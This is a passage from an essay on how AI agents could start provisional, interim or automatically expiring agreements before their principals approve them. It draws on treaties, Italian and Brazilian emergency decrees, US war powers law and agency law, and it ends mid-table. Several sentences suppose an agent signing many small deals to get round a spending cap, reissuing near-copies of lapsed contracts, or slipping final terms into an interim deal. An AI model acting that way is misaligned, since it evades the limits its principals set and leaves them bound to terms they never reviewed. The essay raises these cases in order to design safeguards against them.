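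Article 25 lets a state end provisional application even if the negotiators didn't provide for it. This is the most important treaty rule, and it doesn't carry over to private contracts. There the default is often the opposite, because courts in many countries treat starting to perform a contract as accepting it. If the agents' agreement doesn't address this and the fitter starts work with permission from the homeowner's agent, the homeowner may have lost the right to refuse. To prevent this, the agents would have to state that early work isn't acceptance and that the homeowner can still refuse.

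Agents will also start far more arrangements than governments do. A firm with 1,000 provisional contracts like the copper one, a one-month approval lag and two months' notice would risk $9 million if they all had the same flaw. The firm could cap the total its agents may start before someone has reviewed a sample. Because Article 25 sets no time limit on provisional application, a firm that copied its rules could still have thousands of these contracts running years later that nobody had read.

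## Interim agreements: a smaller deal while the full one waits

Under provisional application, the agreement takes effect while the principal is still considering it, so rejecting it means stopping an agreement already in effect. An interim agreement is a separate deal with narrower terms. If the principal rejects the full deal, the interim one can simply expire.

Instead of starting the kitchen contract at nine in the evening, the homeowner's agent could make a very small interim agreement, paying the firm a few dollars to hold the slot and the price until eight the next morning. If the homeowner then rejects the contract, they lose only the fee. With the numbers used earlier and a perfect review, the hold is worth up to $30 if the agent would otherwise commit to the contract at once, and up to $9 if it could otherwise start work with a right to cancel. If starting work halves the homeowner's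 chance of catching a bad deal, the $9 rises to $22.

Despite its name, the EU–Mercosur Interim Trade Agreement contains essentially all the trade terms of the larger deal, so a parliament that objects to those terms has no smaller deal to fall back on.

### How to build one

Suppose the two fishing countries' agents have agreed on a treaty that permanently divides the fish stock, and the ministers need three months to approve it. Meanwhile, each country could keep 20 boats in port.

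Keeping boats in port is easy to reverse because they can sail again the next day, unlike scrapped boats. That also makes cheating easier, but the other country can send its own boats out just as fast. The two countries' steps match as long as the boats are of similar size and stop on the same day. Satellites can check compliance by counting boats in a harbour, which wouldn't work for a promise to "fish responsibly".

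The agents must also settle what happens when the interim agreement ends. If the ministers approve the treaty, the idle boats could count towards the cuts it requires. If they refuse, or haven't answered after six months, the boats go back to sea. Neither side should be able to cite the figure of 20 boats as a precedent in later talks.

Agents need separate authority to make an interim agreement, as they do for a standstill. The ministers could authorize their agents in advance to agree to tie up as many as 20 boats for up to six months, provided the other side does the same.

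### Why small steps make cheating less tempting

When useful steps can't be reversed, it helps to make each one small. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined two parties who each promise to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each may be tempted to cheat if the other pays first. If they split their gifts into small payments, each can test the other's good faith by risking only a small payment.

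Suppose the cable maker and a foreign firm want to open a joint laboratory, and both boards will vote on it next quarter. In the meantime, their agents agree to swap test records. Each firm has 100,000. Receiving a record is worth $1 to a firm, and giving one away costs it 60 cents in lost advantage, so each firm gains $40,000 from a full swap.

If the two firms swap all their records at once, a firm that sends blank files gets $100,000 worth of data for nothing, and the other loses $60,000. If they swap a tenth of the records each week and stop as soon as one side cheats, the cheating firm can get at most $10,000 worth for nothing. The other firm loses $6,000 that week, and less than that overall if earlier swaps went well.

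The first step could be even smaller. Suppose the firms start by swapping 1,000 records, and each later step is two-thirds of everything swapped so far. After ten steps they have still swapped about 99,000 records, and from the second step on, the gains from earlier swaps cover the loss from being cheated.

| Schedule | Most a cheat can take for nothing | Most an honest firm can lose overall | Chance of an honest partner that makes the swap worthwhile |
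|---|---|---|---|
| One swap | $100,000 | $60,000 | 60% |
| Ten equal steps | $10,000 | $6,000 | 13% |
| Ten steps, starting with 1,000 records | $40,000 | $600 | 1.5% |

The last column assumes that a dishonest partner cheats at the worst moment for the other firm. If the first step is small enough, the swap is worth trying even with a partner who is very probably dishonest.

Watson reached a similar result in a more general model, in which two partners choose how the stakes grow and neither knows whether the other will betray them. *Starting Small and Commitment* shows that the best arrangements generally start small and that untrustworthy partners soon reveal themselves. Two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) finds that starting small is also the only outcome that survives a strict test of whether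 the partners would want to renegotiate.

Firms that trade in small steps are still tempted to cheat on the last one, which in theory can make cooperation fail at every step, as it can in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. The prospect of the full deal can prevent this. Suppose the laboratory is worth $50,000 to each firm, there is a one-half chance that both boards will approve it, and a firm that cheats loses that chance. Cheating on the last of ten equal steps would save a firm $6,000 but lose it an expected $25,000. If the firms traded everything in a single swap, cheating would save $60,000, more than the expected loss.

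The interim deal is therefore safest while the full one still looks likely. With ten equal steps, the last swap is secure as long as the chance of approval is at least 12%. With the growing steps, the last swap is much larger, so the minimum is almost 48%.

Concessions can also weaken a firm's position in the main negotiation. *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games* (Compte and Jehiel, 2004) shows that concessions must be gradual when either side can walk away and each concession improves what the other side would get by doing so. If a firm handed over half its records at once, its partner might no longer have much need for the laboratory.

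The speed at which each side can check the other limits how much small steps can help. If the cable maker needs three weeks to discover that the records it received are fake, it will have sent four weekly batches, worth $40,000. Daily batches over the same ten weeks would reduce that only to about $31,000. AI agents could swap thousands of tiny batches in an hour, but this protects neither firm unless they can check each batch just as quickly.

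### A five-year freeze on missile launchers

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which permanently limited missile defences. They had found it harder to agree on limits for offensive missiles, so for those they signed only an interim agreement, which would last five years unless a fuller one replaced it. Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) describes this interim deal as a holding action.

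The *Interim Agreement* (Federation of American Scientists, 1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. Each could add submarine launchers, up to a ceiling of 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but above a set level every new launcher had to replace an old one. The Department of State (1972) told President Nixon that the Soviet Union would have to start dismantling old launchers by the time its 741st submarine launcher began sea trials. Each side would check the other by satellite and similar means, and promised not to hide anything or interfere with the checks. Either could leave on six months' notice.

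The ABM Treaty needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Because the interim agreement was limited in scope and time, the State Department recommended a joint resolution instead, which needs a majority in each house. The House of Representatives approved the resolution by 330 to 7, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*. The agreement entered into force on 3 October, 130 days after the signing.

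The wait did little harm because the two delegations had agreed that, from the day of signing, neither side would do anything the agreements prohibited unless one of them announced that it wouldn't ratify. In effect, they provisionally applied the interim agreement. This commitment was much stricter than the treaty-law duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose.

Talks on a full treaty began that November but were still going on when the five years ran out. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* reports that in September 1977 the two governments separately announced that they would keep honouring the agreement. They signed the full treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the United States never ratified it. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* recounts that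 both governments said they would respect it anyway, and that President Reagan abandoned the SALT limits on 26 May 1986, 14 years after the signing in Moscow.

### Six months with Iran

In November 2013 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, with the European Union coordinating, to limit its nuclear programme for six months in return for some relief from sanctions. The terms are in the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), available on the website of OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office.

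Iran promised not to enrich uranium above 5%. It would dilute half of its uranium already enriched to 20%, which was closer to weapons grade, and convert the rest into oxide for reactor fuel. It would install no more centrifuges and would give international inspectors daily access to its two enrichment plants. In return, the other governments suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, precious metals and the car industry, and let Iran's existing customers keep buying oil at current levels. The larger sanctions on oil and banking stayed in place.

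Most of these steps were easy to undo, since governments had suspended sanctions rather than repealing them and Iran had kept its centrifuges. Cash was the main exception, because nobody could take it back once Iran had it. The United States and its partners therefore released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen oil revenue in eight instalments, some of them only after inspectors had confirmed that the dilution was on schedule.

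No parliament had to approve any of this. President Obama suspended the American sanctions under powers Congress had already given him, and the text committed his administration, but not Congress, to refrain from new ones. Senators introduced a new sanctions bill within a month, but it never passed.

The plan led to a full deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which negotiators concluded in July 2015 after extending the original six-month term several times. It replaced the interim measures in January 2016, almost two years after they began. Congress had given itself the right to review the full deal, but opponents couldn't get a resolution against it through the Senate. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018.

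The June 2026 memorandum between the United States and Iran was also an interim agreement, with 60 days to negotiate a full one. The United States let Iran sell its oil freely from the start, which Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) called a major concession. In 2013, by contrast, the relief had come in instalments. The memorandum's wording also left open whether Iran could charge ships for passing through the Strait of Hormuz after the 60 days, as Krauss notes in *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026). The term ended on 17 August without the planned peace talks having taken place, according to MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026).

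The instalments probably don't explain the whole difference. The United States could revoke the oil licence and did so within three weeks, so it gave up little by conceding early. The 2013 plan also followed years of sanctions rather than a war, and inspectors could measure uranium far more easily than anyone could measure Iran's "best efforts" to let ships through. During the renewed talks in November, Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), citing the broadcaster Al Arabiya, reported a proposal to cap Iran's enrichment at 3.67%, the same limit as in the 2015 deal.

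### Interim terms that last

Critics of interim agreements worry that they become permanent. The 1972 freeze lasted nearly three times as long as planned, and the 2013 plan four times. End dates didn't prevent this, because both sides preferred to continue. In 1977 the two countries extended the freeze by announcement, so Congress had no new agreement to approve. Still, an interim deal that lasts too long usually binds its principals to less than a full deal would. The 1972 freeze lasted 14 years, but either country could have left it at any time on six months' notice.

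An interim deal can also remove the pressure to finish. In the fishing example, each country gains $6 million a year from full cooperation, so each month without a treaty costs it $500,000. If the idle boats provide a third of that gain, a month's delay costs about $333,000. If they provide nine-tenths, it costs $50,000, and the ministers have little reason to hurry. This can't be avoided entirely, since the purpose of an interim deal is to make waiting cheaper. The problem is worse when the interim terms favor one side, because that side can stall.

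The 2013 plan maintained pressure on Iran by leaving the largest sanctions in place until the full deal. In 1972 the United States threatened that it might leave the ABM Treaty if there was no full agreement on offensive arms within five years. The deadline passed without one, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002. The negotiators of SALT II also postponed hard questions. The Federation of American Scientists describes a plan to put cruise missiles and mobile launchers into a protocol lasting about three years and leave the rest to SALT III, a round of talks that never took place.

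A third worry is that interim terms settle the hard questions in advance. In 1972 the United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,618, and the freeze let the Soviet Union keep its lead. Supporters argued that this was better than five years without an agreement, according to a document published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022). Senator Henry Jackson feared that the unequal numbers would carry over into the permanent treaty. The interim agreement already provided that its terms wouldn't prejudice later talks. At Jackson's urging, Congress also asked the president to seek a treaty that didn't set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. In 1974 the two countries agreed on equal ceilings.

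The interim numbers didn't become permanent, partly because the people approving the small deal also gave instructions for the large one. The greater damage came from the lack of a limit on warheads. The agreement let both sides modernise their missiles, and the United States was already fitting its own with several warheads each. *SALT Treaties* says the continuing growth in warheads seriously undercut the value of both SALT agreements.

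The 2013 interim nuclear deal with Iran settled the hardest question early, which was whether Iran could keep enriching uranium. The Security Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment, but the interim text said the final deal would include an enrichment programme with agreed limits. Iran probably wouldn't have signed otherwise. But anyone who objected to all Iranian enrichment had lost much of the argument before the full deal existed. An AI agent could weaken its principal's position in the same way by putting a sentence about the final terms into an interim deal, so its authority to sign interim deals shouldn't cover such sentences.

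### Which deals divide into steps

Deals for a continuing supply are easy to split into smaller ones. Instead of starting the five-year copper contract described earlier, the agents could sign a separate contract for one month's deliveries at the market price. If the manager then finds that the terms overcharge the buyer by $3,000 a month, the firm has lost $3,000, compared with $30,000 under provisional application with nine months' notice. Access to a service, batches of data and troop withdrawals can also start small. So can inspections, as in the staged AI agreement described earlier.

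Other deals have no small first part that is useful on its own. A seller can't deliver part of a snowboard, and a firm that reveals part of a secret formula may reveal the whole idea. Some projects are worth nothing until they are complete, such as a bridge or a pause in AI development that only works if every major developer joins. A seller who must build a special machine before the first delivery bears nearly all of their costs up front, although the buyer could pay for the machine in stages.

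In many of these cases, the agents can still make an interim deal to keep things as they are while they wait for approval. A house seller can take the house off the market for a week in return for a deposit, and two developers can promise not to start a new training run until their governments answer. Such a deal works less well for copper, because it would give the buyer the free option described earlier.

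AI agents also make it more likely that small interim deals will add up to a large contract that no manager has read. If the cable maker's agent may sign any interim deal worth less than $5,000, it could sign 20 of them with the same supplier, which together could be worth nearly $100,000. The limit should therefore apply to the total outstanding with each supplier, and signing a new interim deal as an old one ends shouldn't reset it.

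## Default expiry: arrangements that end unless people approve them

Agents can put an expiry date on the full agreement, as they do on an interim deal. The fitter could start on the kitchen at once, under a contract that ends at nine the next evening unless the homeowner has approved it by then. Default expiry reverses the burden that provisional application creates. The EU–Mercosur trade agreement continues until somebody stops it, so delay helps its supporters. If it had an expiry date, they would need a vote to keep it.

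Under default expiry, silence counts as a refusal. The agent in the PRESENT experiments that gave its user two minutes to object treated silence as approval. The difference is largest when nobody reads the contract. If no manager ever looked at the five-year copper contract, its $3,000 monthly overcharge would cost the buyer $180,000 over the full term, but about $6,000 if the contract lapsed after 60 days.

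### What the drafters have to decide

The expiry period has to be long enough for the principal to answer. A homeowner who has a one-in-ten chance each hour of checking in will answer within 12 hours 72% of the time, within 24 hours 92% of the time and within 48 hours 99% of the time. But a longer period also leaves a bad deal in force for longer.

A lapse can end the arrangement from that day on, or undo it from the start. Simoncini makes this distinction for laws (2006, in *Tendenze recenti della decretazione d'urgenza in Italia*). When a temporary law ends, judges still apply it to the period when it was in force. When what Simoncini calls a precarious law lapses, judges treat it as if it had never existed. Undoing the arrangement from the start protects the approver better, because the side that acted early keeps nothing. But it is harder on people who relied on the arrangement, and it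 can't reverse physical changes, such as the removal of a sink.

The drafters must also decide who can keep the arrangement alive, and whether the side that started it may start the same thing again after it lapses. Italy, Brazil and the United States have answered these questions differently:

| Rule | Clock | Past effects after a lapse | Who can prolong it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian decree-law, before October 1996 | 60 days | Void, unless parliament saves them | The government, by reissuing it |
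| Italian decree-law, since then | 60 days | Void, unless parliament saves them | Parliament, by making it law |
| Brazilian provisional measure, 1988–2001 | 30 days | Void, unless Congress regulates them | The president, by reissuing it |
| Brazilian provisional measure, since 2001 | 60 days, extended once | Stand, unless Congress decides otherwise | Congress, by making it law |
| US War Powers Resolution | 60 days, plus up to 30 to withdraw | Stand | Congress, by law |
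| US national emergency | One year | Stand | The president |

### Italy's sixty days

Under Article 77 of Italy's constitution, the government can issue a decree with the force of law in extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency. It must send the decree to parliament the same day, and parliament has 60 days to convert it into an ordinary law. Otherwise the decree loses its effect retroactively, though parliament can pass a law to settle the legal consequences of what happened while it was in force.

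For about 20 years this worked roughly as the constitution intended. Governments issued at most one or two decrees a month, and parliament converted more than 90% of them. Then governments began to get round the deadline. On the last day, or the day after, they issued an identical decree, which lasted another 60 days. Simoncini's monthly averages show how reissues took over:

| Period | All decrees per month | New decrees per month |
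|---|---|---|
| 1948–53 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1976–79 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 1987–92 | 8 | 4.1 |
| 1992–94 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 1994–96 | 27 | 3.4 |
| 1996, before the court ruling | 34 | 4 |
| 1996–2001, after the ruling | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2001–06 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

By 1996 about 30 of every 34 decrees were reissues, and the government had reissued one decree, about a state company, 22 times. *La decretazione d'urgenza tra abusi e controlli* (Chinni, 2012) gives totals of 259 decrees in 1993, 327 in 1994 and 296 in 1995.

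Every reissued decree needed a new conversion bill, and hundreds of these bills slowed parliament down. Fewer decrees then became law in time, so the government reissued more of them. Parliament tolerated this partly because it could use reissues to change decrees. If one chamber amended a decree, the government could copy the change into the next reissue.

In July 1996 the government asked parliament to validate the effects of more than 300 lapsed decrees. Parliament objected that it would be voting on matters it knew almost nothing about, because nobody could work out what so many decrees had done. A manager whose agents had signed 300 short contracts in a row would face much the same problem.

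The short expiry period also made the practice hard to challenge in court. By the time a case reached the Constitutional Court, the challenged decree had usually lapsed and a copy had replaced it. In March 1996 the court decided that it could transfer a challenge from a lapsed decree to a later one with the same content.

It used this power in a case that began when someone was charged with transporting and storing waste without a permit. A clause in a decree exempted some people from punishment for such offences. Governments had kept that clause in force since January 1994 through an unbroken series of decrees, none of which parliament had converted into law.

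*Sentenza 360/1996* (1996), issued by the Corte costituzionale in October, struck down the clause and ruled that nobody may break or sidestep the 60-day limit. A government may issue another decree on the same subject only if the new text is substantially different or it has new, extraordinary reasons, which do not include parliament's failure to vote in time. The court argued that reissuing decrees turned a provisional measure into a lasting one and made the word "extraordinary" meaningless. It added that reissuing weakened the penalty for missing the deadline, because people came to expect that parliament would eventually validate the whole chain of decrees.

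The court let a reissued decree stand if parliament converted or validated it. Simoncini thinks the judges were worried about the practical consequences, since 71 decrees were in force that day and a stricter ruling could have invalidated thousands of rules. The compromise almost ended reissuing, and for a few weeks in late summer 1999 Italy had no decree-law in force for the first time in about 40 years.

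### What a firm deadline did to parliament

The ruling ended reissues, but governments kept issuing three or four new decrees a month for the next decade. Chinni argues that the firm deadline strengthened the government. Before 1996, ministers and members of parliament who disagreed could go on negotiating through the next reissue. Afterwards, a decree that people already relied on would lapse on the sixtieth day unless parliament converted it into law, which left less time to seek a compromise. Governments increasingly called confidence votes on conversion bills. These votes tie the government's survival to its preferred text and cut off amendments.

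Di Costanzo's *La produzione legislativa nella XIX legislatura* (2025) reports that the Italian governments of 2013 to 2018 issued 100 decree-laws, of which 83 became law and 17 lapsed, and called confidence votes on 45. The governments of 2018 to 2022 issued 146, of which 104 became law. In the three years to October 2025, parliament converted 95 and 12 lapsed, and the government called confidence votes on 54. Laws converting decrees made up 22% of all laws in the first period, 33% in the second and 38% in the third. In 2025, they were 32 of the 104 laws passed, according to the *Riepilogo annuale leggi per iniziativa* (2026) from the Camera dei deputati, Italy's lower house.

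These numbers don't show how often parliament refused a decree, because governments deliberately let some decrees lapse after moving their contents into others. Parliament amended 88 of the decrees in the latest period, but that count may overstate its scrutiny because governments write some of the biggest amendments themselves.

Still, parliament now votes on nearly every decree within 60 days, which it did not do in 1995. But a decree takes effect before the vote, so refusing it is highly disruptive, and more so because refusal undoes all its effects from the start.

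### Brazil's provisional measures

Brazil's 1988 constitution gave the president a similar power. According to Ipea, a government research institute, the president could issue a provisional measure in important and urgent cases. It had the force of law at once and lapsed if Congress didn't vote within 30 days. Presidents soon began reissuing these too. Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian news site, reports that they could do so every 30 days without limit, and that one measure was reissued 32 times over almost three years. Between 1988 and 2001, presidents issued roughly 600 original measures and reissued measures about 5,500 times.

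Rezende recalls in *A Emenda Constitucional nº 32, de 2001, e as Medidas Provisórias Remanescentes* that critics also blamed Congress for failing to vote.

Brazil fixed the problem by amending its constitution in September 2001. Under the present rule, described in WordDisk's *Provisory measure*, a measure lasts 60 days and can be extended for another 60, after which it lapses unless Congress has approved it. The president can't reissue a lapsed measure in the same annual session of Congress. If Congress passes nothing about the past effects within 60 days of the lapse, whatever people did under the measure remains valid. This protects people who relied on the measure better than the Italian rule does, but it also lets the president keep more of what the measure achieved.

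The amendment also barred provisional measures on some subjects, including the seizure of savings. In 1990 President Fernando Collor had used a provisional measure to freeze people's savings in an attempt to stop inflation. Expiry would have done little to help someone who needed the money during the freeze. An agent's authority could likewise exclude steps that do harm before they expire, even if the expiry period is short.

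The reform left a large gap by removing the expiry dates of measures already in force on the day of the amendment. These measures stayed in force until a later measure revoked them or Congress reached a final decision, so Congress could keep them by doing nothing. One, on digital signatures, was still law two decades later.

### Two American clocks

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 applies default expiry to wars. A president who sends forces into hostilities without congressional approval must report to Congress within 48 hours. On paper, the fighting must end after 60 days, or 90 if the forces need the time to withdraw safely, unless Congress authorises the war.

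The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The report was due by 2 March, so the 60 days ran out by 1 May and the extra 30 by 31 May. Congress had not authorised the war. A truce had begun on 7 April, and the resolution has no rule for how a ceasefire affects the count. But American ships were still blockading Iranian ports in June, so it is hard to argue that hostilities had ended.

Members of Congress had to vote against the war instead of letting the clock end it. The House of Representatives rejected several resolutions against it before passing one in early June by 215 votes to 208 (The Week, *Will US Congress's rebuke of Trump affect the Iran war at all?*, 2026). The Senate followed on 23 June by 50 to 48 (DeCamp, *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution*, 2026). The two chambers had never before both told a president to withdraw forces under the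 1973 law, according to Zengerle (*US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, 2026).

This was a concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature and so probably isn't binding. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can't make law without giving the president a chance to veto it. CBS News called the resolution symbolic (*Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump*). About two weeks after the Senate vote, the June memorandum collapsed and the fighting resumed. The Senate then rejected another attempt to limit the war (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*).

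A binding resolution to end a war would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019 Congress voted to end American support for the Saudi war in Yemen, and President Trump vetoed it. In practice, then, a president can continue a war without the majority approval the law requires unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to stop it.

An Italian decree loses its force without the government having to act, because judges stop applying it. A war, however, continues until the president orders it to stop, and federal courts have generally refused to hear lawsuits by members of Congress to enforce the limit.

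A president can renew a national emergency without anyone else's approval. Under a 1976 law, declaring an emergency gives the president special powers, such as imposing some kinds of sanctions. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors had kept it in force for 46 years by November 2025. More than 40 emergencies were in force that year. Congress can vote to end one, but the president can veto the attempt, as Trump did in 2019 over the emergency at the Mexican border.

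The annual deadline makes a president sign a renewal each year, and it would end an emergency that everyone had forgotten. But it can't protect Congress's power of approval, because the president both renews the emergency and benefits from it.

### Clocks that an agent can't reset

An agent that starts a contract should therefore have no power to renew it or to sign a near-copy when it lapses. An Italian government took over three years to make 22 reissues, but an agent could make as many in a minute. A platform could adapt the Italian court's test and count a new contract as a reissue if it has the same supplier and substantially the same terms, unless the principal has approved it. Agents might respond by changing the terms slightly each time, so the platform would need to compare what the contracts do as well as their wording.

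The lapse should also work without the agent's help. For example, a bank could cancel the agent's payment authorisation after 60 days, whereas an instruction to stop buying copper after 60 days relies on the agent to obey, much as the War Powers Resolution relies on the president to comply.

### The last days before a lapse

Everyone knows the end date in advance, and in the laboratory games described earlier, players who knew when a game would end mostly defected in its last seconds. Suppose a catch limit expires after 60 days and each country needs a week to respond to the other's overfishing. With the payoffs used earlier, a country that overfishes alone in the last week gains about $77,000, and its neighbour loses about $192,000.

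The hope of renewal can prevent this, as the prospect of the joint laboratory did for the two firms. Another year of the limit is worth $6 million to each country, so even a 2% chance of renewal is worth more than the gain from cheating, if cheating would forfeit that chance. But if a minister announces a refusal on day 30, that hope is gone, and a country that keeps its promise for the remaining 30 days risks being cheated. A refusal should therefore end the arrangement immediately for both sides.

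An approaching lapse also gives bargaining power to whichever side would lose less from it. Suppose renewal is worth $6 million to one country and $1 million to the other, and they split the total gain evenly. The first country must pay the second $2.5 million to renew. If the first has sold boats, so that renewal is now worth $10 million to it, the payment rises to $4.5 million. The countries can reduce this problem by agreeing at the start that the ministers may only accept or refuse the existing terms.

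### New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, entered into force in February 2011. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Its term was ten years, which the two governments could extend once by up to five years.

In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to trade an extension of New START for a freeze on all Russian warheads, but ran out of time. The Biden administration extended the treaty unchanged in February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed. The treaty allowed only one extension, so keeping its limits after 5 February 2026 required a new arrangement.

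Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Washington wasn't interested and wanted a better agreement that included China. The treaty lapsed. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

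The six months ended in August without a new agreement, and Kommersant's source said there was no dialogue at all. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Russian state media reported that Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), which is a much weaker commitment than a cap on warheads.

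The lapse doesn't seem to have set off an immediate race. In July, *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), another Russian state media report, quoted Russia's envoy in Geneva blaming Washington for the lapse. Even he said the United States wasn't yet talking about adding warheads outright, but was ready to reload ones it had removed and refit some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Both countries had kept warheads in storage throughout the treaty, so neither needed to cheat before it ended to be ready to add warheads afterward.

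Washington had an offer and preferred to hold out for more, so the limits did not lapse through neglect. But the end date made holding out easy, because a government that disliked the limits could let them lapse by leaving the offer unanswered instead of having to withdraw openly.

### When nobody answers

Neglect is a bigger danger for small deals. In the kitchen example, a deal that nobody reads is worth $60 on average if it continues and at most nothing if it lapses, so default expiry loses money on unread deals.

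Default expiry does better if the deadline makes people read more contracts. Suppose the homeowner reads 30% of contracts that continue by default and 80% of those that would otherwise lapse, that every review is perfect, and that cancelling is free. Continuing by default is then worth $69 per deal, and default expiry is worth $72. If the deadline raised the reading rate only to 70%, default expiry would be worth $63, less than continuing by default. These reading rates are invented, but a firm could measure its own.

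The worst of these losses occur when an arrangement ends completely. It could instead leave limited terms in place after its end date. The fitter could stop work but hold the slot for a few more days, and the fishing countries could return to their old average catch instead of fishing freely. This would give a late principal time to approve, while committing one who never answered to very little.

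## Who pays for the right to back out, and whether people still use it

A contract that lapses without the homeowner's approval protects the homeowner but can leave the fitter with a dismantled kitchen and a wasted day. Provisional application and interim agreements create smaller versions of the same problem. If the principal can refuse cheaply, the other side carries the risk and will charge for it. If refusing is expensive, the principal will approve nearly anything.

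### Paying at the start or on the way out

In the earlier kitchen calculation, the firm charged $5 for the right to cancel, and a homeowner who used it lost another $40. Suppose the firm keeps that $40 and each cancellation costs it $90. If one customer in ten cancels, the firm loses an average of $9 per contract before these payments. Customers who cancel cover $4 of this, and the fee that everyone pays covers the other $5.

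The firm could instead charge everyone $9 and let them cancel free, or charge nothing at the start and $90 for cancelling. The average customer pays $9 either way if the same people cancel.

They probably wouldn't. If cancelling is free, some customers will cancel just because they found a cheaper kitchen. If they make up another tenth of all customers, the fee has to rise to $18, and customers who never cancel pay for those who do. A $90 cancellation charge discourages cancelling too much, because a homeowner who would lose $70 by going ahead will do so rather than pay it.

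### When the other side can leave

Agency law, which applies to AI agents only by analogy, has long dealt with a similar problem, in which an agent makes a contract without authority and the other side tries to back out before the principal ratifies it.

DeMott's *Ratification* compares the principal's right to ratify or refuse a deal to an option, such as the cable maker's right to refuse the copper. While the principal decides, the other side may turn down other business because it believes it has a contract. The 1889 English case Bolton Partners v Lambert gave the principal a strong form of this right. Lambert made an offer to a company, and its managing director accepted without authority. Lambert withdrew the offer, and the company then ratified the acceptance. The Court of Appeal held Lambert to the contract because the ratification took effect from the date of the acceptance.

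Lawyers have criticised the decision ever since. Lord Justice Fry called it "remarkable", according to *The Rule in Bolton v. Lambert*, and thought it raised practical and legal difficulties. Justice Isaacs, dissenting in a 1925 case in the High Court of Australia, said it was not good law.

American law gives the other side more protection. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law, the other side can withdraw at any time before the principal ratifies. Ratification also comes too late if circumstances have changed so much that it would be unfair to hold the other side to the deal. The principal is protected too. If a house burned down while a buyer was deciding whether to ratify its purchase, the seller couldn't force the buyer to go through with it.

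The table compares these rules with three others. Most of it comes from DeMott, and the last row comes from Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*, which reproduces the UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for international contracts.

| Rules | Can the other side withdraw before ratification? | How long does the principal have? |
|---|---|---|
| England | No | A reasonable time |
| United States | Yes | Until ratification would be unfair to the other side |
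| Germany | Yes, unless it knew the agent lacked authority | Two weeks once the other side demands an answer |
| Netherlands | Not just to take a better deal | A reasonable time once the other side demands an answer |
| UNIDROIT Principles | Yes, if it had no reason to know the agent lacked authority | A reasonable time, which the other side can set |

In most of the deals discussed so far, the agents would tell each other that approval was pending, so the rule in Bolton would not apply. According to Legal Bites, an Indian legal education site, an agent who accepts "subject to ratification" creates no contract until the principal ratifies, and the other side can withdraw until then. The fitter could therefore sell the slot to someone else at midnight, and a homeowner who wanted to prevent that would have to pay for a hold.

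The German rule would suit AI agents well, with hours in place of weeks. If the principal doesn't answer in time, the deal lapses, as under default expiry, but the time limit starts only when the other side asks for an answer. A fitter with other customers waiting would ask at once, while one with an empty week might not bother. A European set of contract principles first treated silence after such a demand as approval, and later as refusal.

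### The Bear Stearns guarantee

JPMorgan's deal to buy the investment bank Bear Stearns changed drastically over eight days in March 2008. According to *In re Stearns*, New York judge Cahn's ruling in the shareholders' lawsuit, customers and lenders were abandoning the bank, and on Friday 14 March the Treasury secretary told it to find a stabilising deal by the end of the weekend. Bear Stearns expected to need $60 billion to $100 billion on Monday. On Sunday its board accepted JPMorgan stock worth $2 for each Bear Stearns share.

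Shareholder approval of the merger would take weeks, but customers needed reassurance by Monday morning, so JPMorgan guaranteed many of Bear Stearns's obligations immediately. This was much like provisional application, because the part of the deal that couldn't wait took effect before the vote.

JPMorgan's guarantee of the bank's trades was to last about a year even if the shareholders voted no. A New York Times report quoted by Adams Drafting, a blog about contracts, said that the sentence responsible had been "inadvertently included". The shareholders could have rejected JPMorgan's offer, kept the guarantee and looked for a higher bid. They had some reason to think one was possible, since the shares traded between $3.75 and $7 that week, according to The Shareholder Forum's *Anatomy of a Merger* (2008).

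Even if the sentence was a mistake, it was useful, because a customer making a six-month trade in March would have taken little comfort from a guarantee that might end with a vote in May. The bank's chief executive told the board on 22 March that uncertainty about the guarantee was keeping the market from trading with Bear Stearns.

JPMorgan asked for enough new shares to hold two-thirds of the company. The board refused, and the two sides settled on these changes early on Monday 24 March:

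| Term | 16 March | 24 March |
|---|---|---|
| Price per Bear Stearns share | $2 | About $10 |
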